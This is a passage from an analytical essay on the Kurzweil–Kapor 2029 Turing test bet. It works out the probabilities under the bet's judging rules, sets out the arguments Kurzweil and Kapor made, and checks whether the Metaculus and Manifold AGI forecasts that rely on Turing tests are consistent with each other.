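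3p²(1 − p) + p³

| Chance that one judge calls the computer human (p) | Chance that at least two of three do |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 54% | 56% |
| 73% | 82% |
| 90% | 97% |

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* is compatible with almost any value of p, because the San Diego judges had to choose between two witnesses, while the bet's judges give a separate verdict on every candidate. A judge who always found GPT-4.5 slightly more convincing than the person would pick it in every San Diego game, but in the bet she might call both of them human, or both machines, depending on how suspicious she was. The win rate therefore doesn't justify setting p to 73%, which would give the model an 82% chance of meeting the first condition.

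Two-party tests come closer. In Jones and Bergen's controlled version, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. That rate would give it a 56% chance of meeting the bet's first condition, though those conversations lasted only five minutes.

Over two hours, small differences in reliability matter a great deal. Suppose the computer sends each judge 100 replies, and a judge calls it human unless a reply gives it away. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the computer convinces a given judge 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and meets the first condition 30% of the time. If the chance is 0.2%, these figures rise to 82% and 91%.

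The formula also assumes that the judges' verdicts are independent. They probably wouldn't be, because all three judges interview the same computer and may find the same weakness. If the judges always agreed, the chance of fooling at least two would be p. That chance would fall from 82% to 73% for a computer with a p of 73%, and rise from 22% to 30% for one with a p of 30%.

What the committee tells the judges could matter just as much. If the judges know that exactly one candidate is a computer, each may label only one candidate a machine. If they all guessed at random, each would then call the computer human three times out of four, and the computer would meet the first condition 84% of the time. If the judges instead tossed a coin for each candidate, it would do so 50% of the time.

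### Ranking the computer against the foils

The second condition stops a computer from winning just because the judges are generous. If they call all four candidates human but agree that the computer seems the least human, the computer fails. In another invented trial, the first two judges call the computer human and the third calls it a machine, so it meets the first condition.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
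|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The median is the middle of the three ranks. The computer's median of 2 equals those of Foils B and C, so it meets the second condition and passes the trial. The outcome can depend on how one judge orders two of the humans. If Judge 3 had put Foil B third and Foil C second, without changing the computer's rank, Foil B's median would have been 3. The computer would then have matched only Foil C and failed.

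That can happen only when the computer's median is 2. With a median of 1, it always fails, because at least two judges ranked every foil above it. With a median of 3 or 4, it always passes, because at most one foil can have a higher median. To beat a median of 3, a foil needs a median of 4, which requires first place from two judges, and there are only three first places.

If the judges couldn't tell the computer from the foils and ranked everyone at random, the computer would meet the ranking condition with a median of 3 or 4 in half of trials and with a median of 2 in another 6%. If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, any computer that meets the ranking condition also meets the first one. Under that assumption, a perfect imitation of a person would pass a single trial 56% of the time and fail the other 44% by chance.

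### How many trials, and how many attempts?

Kurzweil's rules call for at least three trials in each session, but they don't specify whether a computer must pass one, most or all of them. They also don't specify whether the same judges and foils would take part in every trial. If the same judges did, they could learn to recognise the computer.

The table shows the computer's chance of passing a session of three trials under each interpretation, assuming the trials are independent. The middle row gives the chance for a perfect imitation.

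| Chance of passing one trial | Must pass at least one | Must pass at least two | Must pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 10% | 1% |
| 56% | 92% | 59% | 18% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% | 51% |

If one pass in three trials were enough, a computer that usually failed would have about an even chance of success. If all three were required, even a perfect imitation would usually fail. Requiring two avoids both extremes, though a perfect imitation would still fail about four sessions in ten. The committee writes the detailed procedures, including a way to break its own deadlocks, so before a session it would presumably decide how many passes are required.

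Kurzweil can also try more than once. He, his designee, another committee member or the Long Now Foundation may call a session "from time to time", though the foundation doesn't have to hold more than two before the final one in 2029 if it finds the extra work excessive. Kurzweil needs only one pass before the end of 2029 to win, so a failed session doesn't lose him the bet, though it costs him money if he paid for it.

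Extra attempts can only help Kurzweil. A computer with a 10% chance of passing each session would have a 27% chance of passing at least one of three. The rule for combining trials makes a larger difference. Over three sessions of three trials, a computer with a 10% chance in each trial would have a 61% chance of winning the bet if one successful trial were enough, but only 8% if it had to pass two trials in the same session. These figures overstate the benefit of retrying one model, which would probably repeat its mistakes. Kurzweil could choose a better model each time, but the committee could also choose better judges.

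### Language against experience

Kurzweil and Kapor agreed that passing the test would be very difficult, and they bet on whether a computer would do it by the deadline. Kurzweil started from the idea that written language can represent human-level thinking. A judge may ask about science, the news, the witness's past or how something feels, and switch quickly between them. He concluded that a machine would need human-level intelligence to pass with a competent judge, and that no set of tricks or method simpler than those underlying human intelligence would get it through "a properly designed Turing test".

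GPT-5 is an awkward case for this argument because it passed a fifteen-minute test but failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Kurzweil could answer that the test was too short to count as properly designed. But if he rejected the test whenever a machine passed without human-level ability, his claim would be true by definition.

Kurzweil also explained how he expected machines to pass the test. He estimated that matching the human brain would take about 20 million billion operations per second. He got this figure by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 transactions per second. He expected ordinary chips to reach that speed before 2020. The software was the harder problem, but he thought engineers would solve it by studying the brain, perhaps with scanners the size of blood cells. The machine would then educate itself by reading "all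 human literature".

Kapor thought that a machine could not pass the Turing test by reading alone. He argued that people have bodies, emotions and surroundings, and learn mostly from experience. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning they can't put it fully into words, so it never gets into books. A machine that had read a whole library would still lack this knowledge, and a smart, determined judge could expose the gap by asking about human experience. Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, because he thought the SAT depended on recalling facts.

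Kapor thought that a machine without human experience would fail to pass as human, whereas Searle's Chinese Room argument allows that a machine without understanding might converse perfectly. A convincing performance would therefore be evidence against Kapor's argument but not Searle's.

Kurzweil's essay answered both main points. He accepted that a machine needs a body, but thought a virtual one would do and would be easier to build than an artificial brain. He agreed that responding well to emotion is the most complex thing people do, and called it the heart of the test. But he thought the brain does this, with hormones adding only a little complexity, so a machine that reproduced the brain's abilities could do it too. The test also requires only convincing reactions to feelings, and Kurzweil denied that any objective test could show whether a machine really had feelings.

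Language models have since passed short tests in a way that neither man described. Their developers trained them largely on text, which Kapor thought would fail, and did so without the brain scanning or the body, even a virtual one, that Kurzweil thought necessary. In the San Diego tests, questions about human experience were among the least useful for identifying the models.

Kapor had a more determined judge in mind, though, and a model would find it hard to talk for two hours about a life it never had. The model that couldn't talk convincingly to rock climbers about fear failed in the way he predicted. Nobody has tested whether today's best models would do better in two-hour conversations with skilled judges.

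### Would a win show human-level AI?

Under the bet's rules, Kurzweil wrote, a computer that the judges cannot reliably identify "is considered to have demonstrated human-level intelligence". He made the same link in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, where he expected computers to pass a Turing test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, 2015).

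The bet's outcome, however, depends only on the judges' verdicts and rankings. Suppose a computer passes in 2029 but can't complete a week-long project that an ordinary professional could. Kurzweil would win the bet, but the computer would be a counterexample to his argument that only a machine with human-level intelligence could pass.

Kurzweil and Kapor could amend the rules to try to stop a computer that can do little besides chat from winning. They allowed themselves to make changes if the rules are inconsistent with one another, unfair, impossible to carry out, or in conflict with "Alan Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine". If such a computer seemed likely to win, Kapor could invoke Turing's intent and propose that judges spend part of each interview teaching the candidates something new. But Kurzweil would have to agree to a change that made him less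 likely to win. The committee can amend the rules itself only if one of the two men is unavailable.

Kurzweil's recent descriptions of AGI require more than his rules for the bet. In 2024 he told Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted that by 2029 "we'd reach the Turing test and also AGI", meaning a computer that can do basically anything a human can. On the *Moonshots* podcast in January 2026, he described AGI as expert-level performance in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from all of them. No person has that breadth, so a computer would have to hide most of it to seem human, and the bet's judges could not check for it.

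### Eugene Goostman, and the bet since then

When the University of Reading announced in June 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, people congratulated Kurzweil on winning his bet. He replied that this was premature, objecting that presenting the bot as a 13-year-old who wasn't a native English speaker restricted the conversation, and that five-minute conversations were short enough for a bot to fool naive judges.

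He also published his own conversation with the bot. It lost track of what he had told it and repeated itself word for word. When he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there, it replied that it had forgotten the number. Kastrenakes, in *Google futurist Ray Kurzweil and other experts say chatbot didn’t pass Turing*, reported that other technologists rejected the claim too.

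According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether Eugene Goostman's result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, and Kapor answered "Not at all". Even if the program had kept fooling a third of the judges for two hours, the formula gives it only a 26% chance of meeting the first condition.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted a period in which people would claim that machines had passed the Turing test and knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk the claims. He thought a machine would pass long before most people agreed that one had.

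Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since language models began to pass short Turing tests. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him saying on *Moonshots*, about ten months after Jones and Bergen posted GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, that he still predicts AGI for that year. He expected systems in 2026 that "remind us of AGI" but thought people would not be convinced until later, perhaps in 2027 or 2028.

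Neither Kapor nor the Long Now Foundation appears to have commented publicly on the results of 2025 and 2026, and there is no sign that anyone has called a session. Forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, have given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

Manifold's prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* pays out only when the foundation announces a winner. A commenter on another Manifold market argued that Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules, because nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. That prediction about training is doubtful, since GPT-4.5 needed only a persona prompt to pose as a person for five minutes, and anyone can download LLaMa and train it further. The companies with the strongest models might still refuse to enter them,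 which would leave Kurzweil with a weaker one.

The same user suggested that one of the men might concede without a test. Kapor might decide that computers could pass even if their developers had trained them not to pretend to be human, or Kurzweil might accept that no suitable computer would take part. The published terms include no procedure for conceding, though the two men could presumably agree on one. Otherwise, someone has to organise 72 hours of interviews, enough for three trials, before the end of 2029.

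## How do AGI forecasting questions use Turing tests, and are the forecasts consistent?

Kurzweil and Kapor wrote rules for a test that somebody would stage for them, whereas forecasting sites need rules that their staff can apply to whatever researchers and companies do. Several of the best-known rules for recognising AGI include a Turing test.

On Metaculus, each forecaster gives a probability distribution over possible dates. The site combines these into a community forecast with a median and two quartiles, the dates by which 25% and 75% of the probability falls. The weak-AGI and general-AI questions each include a Turing test as one of four conditions. Other Metaculus questions ask about a Turing test alone, including the test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, so we can check whether the forecasts are consistent.

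### The weak-AGI question and the Loebner silver medal

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date of the first single system able to meet these conditions:

- reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize"
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the solver uses common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
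- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls

A typical college-educated person should find all of these easy. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, did not have "weakly" in its title. The change matters because people tend to read the forecast as a date for AGI. When a reader asked in the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI after GPT-4, Erich Grunewald replied that the forecast was about "these specific resolution criteria".

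The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest whose silver medal nobody won. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses archived pages to describe the format of the 2018 finals. Four judges, four programs and four people took part in four rounds. In each round, each judge had 25 minutes to question one program and one person by instant message. Each program faced 100 minutes of questioning in all and needed to fool two of the four judges to win silver.

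With only four judges, the result depends partly on luck, and the post notes that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose. The figures on the left are the probability that each judge, deciding independently, picks the program as the human. Those on the right are the program's chance of fooling at least two of the four.

| Chance of fooling one judge | Chance of fooling at least two of four |
|---|---|
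| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 59% | 81% |
| 73% | 94% |

A program that nobody could tell from a person would fail to win the medal about three times in ten. The last two rows use the win rates of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 in San Diego. Both models would have been strong favourites if those rates had stayed the same, but the Loebner judges had more time and, according to the post, were experts.

The Loebner Prize contest last took place in 2019, in a very different format without judges, so nobody can win its silver medal any more. In September 2021, a Metaculus user nevertheless opened Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). Five people forecast on it, and Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" about a month later.

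The weak-AGI question can still be resolved after the end of the contest because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win. But somebody has to decide which tests are of that type. The San Diego experiments used the same three-party format, and GPT-4.5 fooled well over half its judges, but the games lasted five minutes, or fifteen in the later experiment, and the judges were students and paid volunteers. The clause also requires the system to pass "reliably", without specifying how many sessions would show that.

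### Is the Turing test the hardest of the four conditions?

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that it is, because it's the only adversarial one. A benchmark has the same questions for every system, while a judge who discovers a weakness can spend the rest of the session on it. The post cites its author's experience with the online game *Human or Not?*, where an unpractised judge could typically tell a person from a bot in two minutes of questioning. The game's own data give this less support, since players caught only 60% of the bots.

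Unlike the finals, the Loebner selection round consisted of 20 fixed questions with no follow-up. The post guesses that a suitably trained GPT-4 would look human in that round but not in the finals. Steve Worswick, the creator of the 2018 bronze medallist, Mitsuku, had added that a program must not show too much knowledge. The post expects developers to fix excess knowledge fairly easily with training or prompting, as the San Diego persona prompt later did.

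When the post appeared, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four conditions by July 2024. The post described this as hard to imagine, and it did not happen. The question was still open two years later.

A commenter replied that forecasters should instead consider the complete automation of AI software research, which would soon lead to a system able to win the silver medal. This is the argument that a human-level AI could repeat the work needed to build a machine that passes a Turing test. The response was that automating research by July 2024 would be even harder, because a machine can pass for human without being a genius researcher.

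Events since 2023 make it look less obvious that the Turing test will be the last condition met. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system, and didn't mention the Turing test. A model could also easily be good enough at the SAT mathematics and still break the rule on training data, because a model that has learned from much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. Companies rarely disclose what they trained on. Experts with 25 minutes might still catch today's models, but nobody has run that test, so we don't know which condition is hardest.

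### The general-AI question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a higher standard, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its wording for a play-money market. A single system must be able to:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio files, as in an ordinary messaging app
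- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, given suitable robotic parts and human-readable instructions
- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a broad question-and-answer benchmark, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with a single attempt at each

The judges must ask "interesting and difficult questions" that favour the human participants, and try to unmask the machine. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators think the test was well designed. The weak-AGI conditions are supposed to be easy for a typical graduate, but each condition here only has to be one that some humans can meet.

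The question resolves when the first of three things happens: somebody demonstrates a system that meets every condition, a system's developers state confidently and credibly that it can, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decides by majority vote. So the question can resolve without anyone holding a two-hour Turing test.

The question resolves to the date when somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities. If a company describes a system in 2029 and a test in 2031 shows that it meets the conditions, the answer is 2029. The answer therefore approximates the date when a machine became able to pass, whereas the Kurzweil–Kapor bet depends on a public demonstration before a deadline.

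### A clause that can delay the date but never bring it forward

A question with several conditions resolves when a system meets the last of them. If one developing system meets the four conditions at times T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄, then the question's date is:

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

Suppose a system meets the two benchmark conditions in 2025 and 2026, passes the Turing test in 2028 and assembles the model car in 2031. The answer is 2031. If the system passes the Turing test in 2026, the answer is still 2031, but if it doesn't pass until 2034, the answer becomes 2034.

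Likewise, the chance that a system will have met all the conditions by a given year can't exceed its chance of meeting the least likely one. A forecaster who gives the Turing test a 60% chance by 2030 and the model car 40% can't consistently give general AI more than 40%. So news that a system has passed a Turing test should move a forecaster's median date earlier only if they thought the Turing clause might be among the last conditions met.

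The clause can delay the question's resolution until well after a very capable system arrives. A judge can expose most commercial assistants by asking for instructions to make a chemical weapon, because they will refuse in a recognisable way. If no company builds a version that behaves differently, the question could stay open even if the underlying model does most office work.

But the conditions may also be too weak, because every task on the list is short. A system might meet all of them and still be unable to run a month-long project. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the question's author would hesitate to call the winning system AGI. Only seven people traded, so this figure is closer to an informal poll than a market forecast.

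### When a hard Turing test stands for AGI

Some forecasters drop the other conditions and define AGI by a hard Turing test alone. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the question on the Kurzweil–Kapor test, offered Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) as a clearer definition than his earlier one. "Long" means the conversation lasts at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means every judge and human witness has an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges try in good faith to unmask the machine and the human witnesses try to show that they are human.

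These are the strictest judges in any of the questions, but the pass mark is lenient. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, half the judges need only rate it more human than one of them. Judges guessing at random would name the machine as the impostor one time in six, but it would still pass if the actual judges named it half the time.

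The question resolves when somebody publishes a credible document showing that a machine has passed such a test, so it stays open if a capable machine exists but no one recruits the experts. Manifold's *AGI When?* avoids this problem by asking for the year in which a system exists that is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test", and refers traders to Barnett's question and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet for criteria. But without an actual test, it is hard to tell whether a system qualifies. One trader asked how anyone could know that present-day AI wouldn't already pass, and another answered that there probably weren't any tests planned.

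Traders disagreed about what GPT-4.5's 73% win rate showed. One called it strong evidence that AI could pass the full test already or would very soon. Another was unimpressed by the judges, since people who pick the machine more than half the time do worse than chance. A third thought that "high quality" meant AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as the human witnesses, and hours for each interview, none of which GPT-4.5's games had.

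Manifold's headline figure for this market is a probability-weighted mean, which is easy to mistake for a median. At one point the page gave 2031 as the expected year, while a trader who added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 got 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. Both can be right, because the mean is 2031 if 62% of the probability averages 2027 and the other 38% averages 2037 or 2038.

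Manifold's mean also jumped from 2036 in March 2026 to 2046 in May. Since the scale ends at 2050, a mean of 2046 would need about 80% of the probability on 2050 if the rest were on 2030. No news that spring justified such a late forecast, so the figure reflects the market's mechanics more than its traders' beliefs.

Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, also used an adversarial Turing test to define AGI. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* called this "an odd definition to forecast on". The commenter argued that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy, and that a machine that passed might have little economic effect because it was too expensive to replace human labour or because regulation held it back. They wanted forecasts of economic impact instead, such as GDP growth.

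### Do the forecasts obey the probability rule?

If A entails B, then A can't be more likely than B to have happened by a given date. The table shows four Metaculus forecasts from 30 October 2025. The last column gives the estimated probability by the end of 2029, assuming that probability is spread evenly between one quartile and the next. The figure for the bet is a direct forecast instead.

| Question | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | By the end of 2029 |
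|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | | October 2027 | | Over 50% |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | November 2026 | May 2029 | October 2033 | About 54% |
| General AI | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | About 32% |
| Kurzweil–Kapor test passed | | | | 85% |

A general AI must be able to pass a two-hour adversarial test, so we'd expect some machine to be able to pass one by the time general AI arrives. The forecasts are consistent with this, since each quartile for the long test falls before the matching one for general AI. But general AI doesn't strictly entail passing the long test, because the general-AI question doesn't require expert judges and dates a system from its first description, while the long test counts only once a result is published. A forecaster could coherently expect general AI first if she thought nobody would run Barnett's long test.

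The four years between the two medians also suggest that forecasters didn't expect the Turing test to be the last requirement met. The most likely cause of the delay is assembling the model car, since robots do poorly outside controlled settings. So the order of the dates doesn't show that forecasters see passing the test as a step towards general AI.

The forecasts put weak AGI before general AI. This order also seems natural, but the wording of the questions doesn't require it. The general-AI conditions don't include Montezuma's Revenge, so a system could meet all of them and still fail the weak-AGI question. For the same reason, passing the long test wouldn't settle the weak-AGI question.

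Only the Kurzweil–Kapor forecast is inconsistent with the others. The long-test forecast has a median of May 2029 and an upper quartile of October 2033, so it gives a probability of at least 50% but less than 75% by the end of 2029. Barnett's question on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet stood at 85%. If every computer that passed the Kurzweil–Kapor test had also passed the long test by the end of 2029, the long-test probability would have to be at least 85%.

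To hold both views consistently, a person would have to give at least a 10% probability to a computer passing the bet's test by 2030 with no published pass in the long test by then. With the interpolated 54%, that minimum rises to 31%.

Some of that gap is defensible. The bet doesn't require its judges to be experts on AI, and the Long Now Foundation has a reason to hold a session before 2030, while nobody is obliged to organise Barnett's test. But the bet is harder in other ways. The computer must do at least as well as two of the three foils in the rankings, rather than beat one in five. Under the middle reading of the rules, in which a computer must pass two trials out of three, even a perfect imitation would pass a single session only 59% of the time. A forecast of 85% therefore depends on several sessions, a more generous reading of the rules or lenient judges, and it gives little weight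 to the possibility that no computer is good enough or that no company enters one.

Manifold traders were less confident. Their market on the bet put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 60% in July 2025, and a related market listed beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* stood at 52%. Both are close to the long-test figure of 54%, although traders betting on Kurzweil also had to allow for the risk that nobody would organise a session.

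The mismatch doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent, because the two Metaculus questions had different forecasters, 525 on the bet and 175 on the long test. If the same people had answered both and each had followed the rule, their medians would have followed it too. Outdated forecasts may also have contributed. In an earlier copy of Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?*, the median was December 2028 with 171 forecasters, so only four more people had joined by the time the median reached May 2029.

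### The forecasts in 2026

The two AGI questions had moved a good deal by October 2026.

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI, median | General AI, median | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

Weak AGI comes before general AI throughout the forecasts, including at the quartiles. In October 2026, the Metaculus quartiles were September 2026 and November 2029 for weak AGI, and March 2028 and October 2036 for general AI.

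The lower quartile for weak AGI, 23 September 2026, was already in the past. This makes sense if the weak-AGI question, like the general-AI question, uses the date a system was first described. Forecasters would then be giving about a 25% chance that a qualifying system already existed but Metaculus had yet to recognise it. A year earlier, their median date was October 2027.

The median forecast for general AI is now 18 months after the October 2025 median for the long test, down from four years, though the two forecasts were made at different times with different information. The probability of general AI by the end of 2029 has risen from about 32% to about 42%. If the long-test forecast has stayed at 54%, the two still obey the rule. If forecasters moved general AI much earlier still without changing the long-test forecast, they would have to explain why a machine able to pass the test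 wouldn't have passed it.

### Why did weak AGI move later while models were passing tests?

Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of weak AGI moved from April 2027 at the end of August 2025 to October 2027 by the end of October, June 2028 by June 2026, and August 2028 in July 2026. GPT-4.5's result had been public since March 2025. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Jones and Bergen published the paper that includes GPT-5's pass, and the Finnish judges failed to beat chance against ChatGPT 5.2.

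Forecasters don't appear to have explained the move. In October 2025, the factors users listed on the question included a Chinese attack on Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the grid and, presumably as a joke, an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. None of the leading factors was about Turing tests.

The passage of time is enough to account for the change. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that weak AGI would arrive by 9 January 2026. If that date passes with no qualifying system and nobody has learned anything else, the remaining 75% of the probability becomes the whole forecast. The new median is then the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance of arrival (25% plus half of 75%). That is halfway in probability between the old median of April 2027 and the old upper quartile of June 2030. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates gives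 November 2028, but forecasts usually put more of it near the start of such an interval, so the new median is probably some months earlier.

The actual median was within a few months of that, so forecasters needn't have become more pessimistic about any of the four conditions. The time that had passed without a qualifying system could explain the change. The calculation overstates this effect if some forecasters thought that a qualifying system already existed but had not yet been recognized.

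Waiting can't explain the reversal between July and October 2026, when the median moved almost a year earlier. Forecasters must have raised their estimate of some system's abilities or of how favorably Metaculus would judge it, but they gave no clear reason for that either. Because the question depends on all four conditions, we can't tell from the move what they thought about the Turing test.

Earlier medians had moved much faster. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median date for weak AGI was 2050 when the question was new, then October 2042, and about a year later January 2026. The January 2026 date passed without a resolution, as did the October 2025 date that Metaculus showed when the Manifold market on weak AGI opened.

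### From a silver-level pass to AGI

Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) seems to measure directly how closely a Turing test and AGI are linked. It asks how long after a silver-level pass somebody will develop an AGI system. In October 2025, the median from 41 forecasters was 1.33 years, with quartiles of 1.07 and 2.84.

The 1.33-year figure probably relies on a weaker definition of AGI than its title suggests. The question opened in May 2020, three months before the general-AI question existed, when the natural definition of AGI on the site was the older question that later became the weak-AGI question. A silver-level pass is one of that question's four conditions. If this reading is right, the figure measures how long it takes one system to meet the other three conditions as well, and it can't be less than zero.

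The other forecasts support this reading. Subtracting 1.33 years from the weak-AGI median of October 2027 gives a silver-level pass in about June 2026, while subtracting it from the general-AI median of June 2033 gives February 2032. In Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, 791 forecasters had put the chance at 60%, which is roughly compatible with mid-2026 but hard to reconcile with 2032. The subtraction is only a rough check, because the median of a gap needn't equal the gap between two medians, and the 41 forecasters weren't the same group as the others.
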